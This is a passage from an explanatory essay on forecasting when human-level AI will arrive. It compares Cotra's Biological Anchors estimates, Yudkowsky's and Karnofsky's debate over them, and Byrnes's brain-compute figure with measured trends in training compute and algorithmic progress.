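H was the input she was least sure of. A model that answers customers' phone calls might need to finish a call before anyone can tell how well it did, so an example would last a few minutes. But much of what it has to learn is how to write sensible English, which it can learn one word at a time. For abilities that evolution shaped over whole generations, an example might last years. The median estimates ranged from 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP depending on H.

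Cotra combined these estimates with others, including one for the computation in a person's upbringing and one for all the computation in animal brains over evolutionary history. Epoch AI explains that she gave these biological comparisons a combined weight of 90% and left 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low. She then projected when developers could afford the training. According to *Biological Anchors*, she estimated a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052, and a nearly 80% chance by 2100.

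In this formula, moving the line between seeing and thinking changes training compute by a larger factor than it changes F, because lowering F also lowers P, and a smaller model needs fewer examples. If α is between 0.5 and 1 (an assumption for this illustration), halving F reduces training compute by a factor of 2.8 to 4, and a 15-fold change in F changes it by a factor of 58 to 225.

Even a factor of 225 is small compared with the ten-million-fold range that comes from H. Cotra also had little need for the line, because she took her brain estimate from Carlsmith, who relied mainly on synapses and spikes. She did distinguish vision from general intelligence when she estimated P. She set aside pure image-processing models, which can perform more than 100 FLOP per parameter, as less representative of a transformative model. Giving them more weight would have lowered P and therefore the training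 compute.

Cotra relied mainly on image classifiers to forecast how quickly algorithms would improve, and this other inference from vision caused more trouble. Between 2012 and 2019, the compute needed to train a classifier to the accuracy of AlexNet, an influential early network, fell 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. She expected slower progress towards transformative AI, partly because researchers can't directly optimise for a system nobody has built.

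*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares Cotra's assumption of about 30% a year with a measured rate of about 200%. It attributes the error partly to the choice of an easy task, on which researchers had already made the simplest improvements. Over ten years, growth at the two rates differs by a factor of more than 4,000, which is far more than any plausible movement of the line would change the estimate. With the measured growth rates, Tom Davidson's later version of the model puts human-level AI at 2030.

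### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thinks that making such calculations more precise is pointless. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he argues that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at a given level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot the first but not the second, and they know almost nothing about the third.

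A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that human-level AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts, because we know that brains and chips use energy in very different ways. Yudkowsky argues that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems reasonable only because we know so little about how either would produce intelligence.

He also expects the brain to be inefficient. Most neurons fire fewer than 200 times a second, so any task the brain completes in half a second can involve only about 100 sequential steps. The brain compensates by performing an enormous number of operations at once. A chip can perform a billion steps one after another, and some jobs need far fewer total operations when done in sequence. He therefore thinks human-level AI is possible with less compute than the brain uses, and that the amount required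 falls as knowledge improves.

If he is right, finding the exact end of the visual cortex would refine an estimate that has little to do with when AI arrives. His imaginary Moravec defends rough estimates by saying that an error of three orders of magnitude "is just 10 years of Moore's Law". That assumes the compute a given sum buys doubles every year. If it doubled every two years, the error would amount to 20 years.

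In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy argues that the method is useful for setting limits. He reasons that once developers can afford a brute-force route to transformative AI, someone may take that route or find a cheaper one. The estimate is therefore a soft upper bound on the date, and a new approach to AI would make the date earlier without contradicting the estimate. Karnofsky defends the method on the same grounds in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, while agreeing with most of the specific criticisms he had heard.

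Yudkowsky doubted even the upper bound, because nobody knew whether the brute-force route would work. He suspected that a GPT-style language model scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond the level of GPT-3, the leading model of 2020. Later models improved far beyond that point, and *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that progress with scale has mostly remained predictable, so Karnofsky's side has the better record on this question so far.

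Yudkowsky was closer on timing, since he expected human-level AI before 2050 whether or not existing methods were enough. He also gave the mixture-of-experts model as an example of a modest design change that could upset Cotra's calculation. Such a model uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, as Nemotron 3 Ultra and many other large models now do.

The two sides also disagree about Moravec's 1988 forecast of human-level AI. Yudkowsky takes the forecast date to be about 2010 and treats the forecast as a failure of the whole approach. Karnofsky reads it as 2010 to 2020 and finds it impressive for its time, when most people would have said such machines were nowhere near. An error of one or two decades is small in a forecast made that far ahead, but that doesn't show that the forecast came close because of the retina calculation.

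### A gaming computer as a brain

Byrnes also starts from the brain but reaches a much lower figure than Cotra. He asks how much compute a finished system would need to match an exceptional scientist, John von Neumann, once people had spent a few years making the system efficient. He answers that 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would be more than enough. He gives a 75% probability that a single gaming computer from January 2023, with an RTX 4090 graphics card, would be sufficient.

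He narrows Carlsmith's range for spikes arriving at synapses to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ per second, and allows one FLOP for each. He then argues that a sensible program would need much less compute, perhaps 100 times less, because it could carry out the brain's methods without simulating its neurons.

Old video games show how much computation this can save. The Super Nintendo, a console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer struggled to imitate it perfectly on a computer a thousand times faster, but less exact imitations had run well on 25-megahertz computers in the 1990s, sometimes with adjustments for individual games. Byrnes gives no calculation for the brain's factor of 100. Applying it in full would lower his estimate to between 10¹¹ and 10¹² FLOP/s.

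Memory could be a greater obstacle than speed. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses needed one byte, the system would need 100,000 gigabytes. Byrnes thinks the brain holds at most about 100 billion bits of learned information, or 12.5 gigabytes, which a gaming card can store. A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* also objected to the speed figure, because graphics cards reach 10¹⁴ FLOP/s only on large, regular blocks of arithmetic, whereas brain activity is sparse, with few neurons firing at any moment.

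Where vision ends hardly matters to this estimate. Removing half the brain's work would halve it, while the choice between simulating neurons and reproducing their function changes it by a factor of 100 or more. Forecasters differ by even more. When Byrnes wrote, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, 3,000 times his figure, for a system that could pass a less demanding test.

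### Counting the compute of real systems

Forecasters in 2026 have less need to look to the brain for a trend, because they can measure how much compute developers use, how quickly algorithms improve, and how long people would take to do the tasks that AI systems complete. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks these task times. Cotra had to consider tasks of seconds, hours or years without knowing which would matter. By the time of *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, AI systems had mastered most tasks that take people seconds and were approaching tasks that take a day.

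GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020. At the measured growth rate of 10.7-fold a year, the largest training runs would reach the equivalent of about 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods after six years. They would reach 10³¹, the lowest of Cotra's median training estimates, about two years later, and 10³⁸ in the mid-2030s. The measurements show how quickly compute is growing, but the 10³¹ and 10³⁸ figures are still based on estimates of the brain's computation.

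Removing most of the biological comparisons from Cotra's model barely changes its forecast, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out. This makes the forecast date less sensitive to any one comparison, but the remaining one still assumes that human-level AI needs roughly as much compute as a brain.

Measurement has gone further for running compute. Anyone who knows a model's active parameters and its speed can calculate its FLOP/s directly, without deciding which parts of the brain it replaces. Nemotron 3 Ultra, for example, writes competition-level proofs at about 5.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s per stream, and that figure doesn't depend on v. But this method only works for tasks that a system can already do. No robot yet cooks and cleans as well as a person, so we can't yet measure the compute for that job this way.
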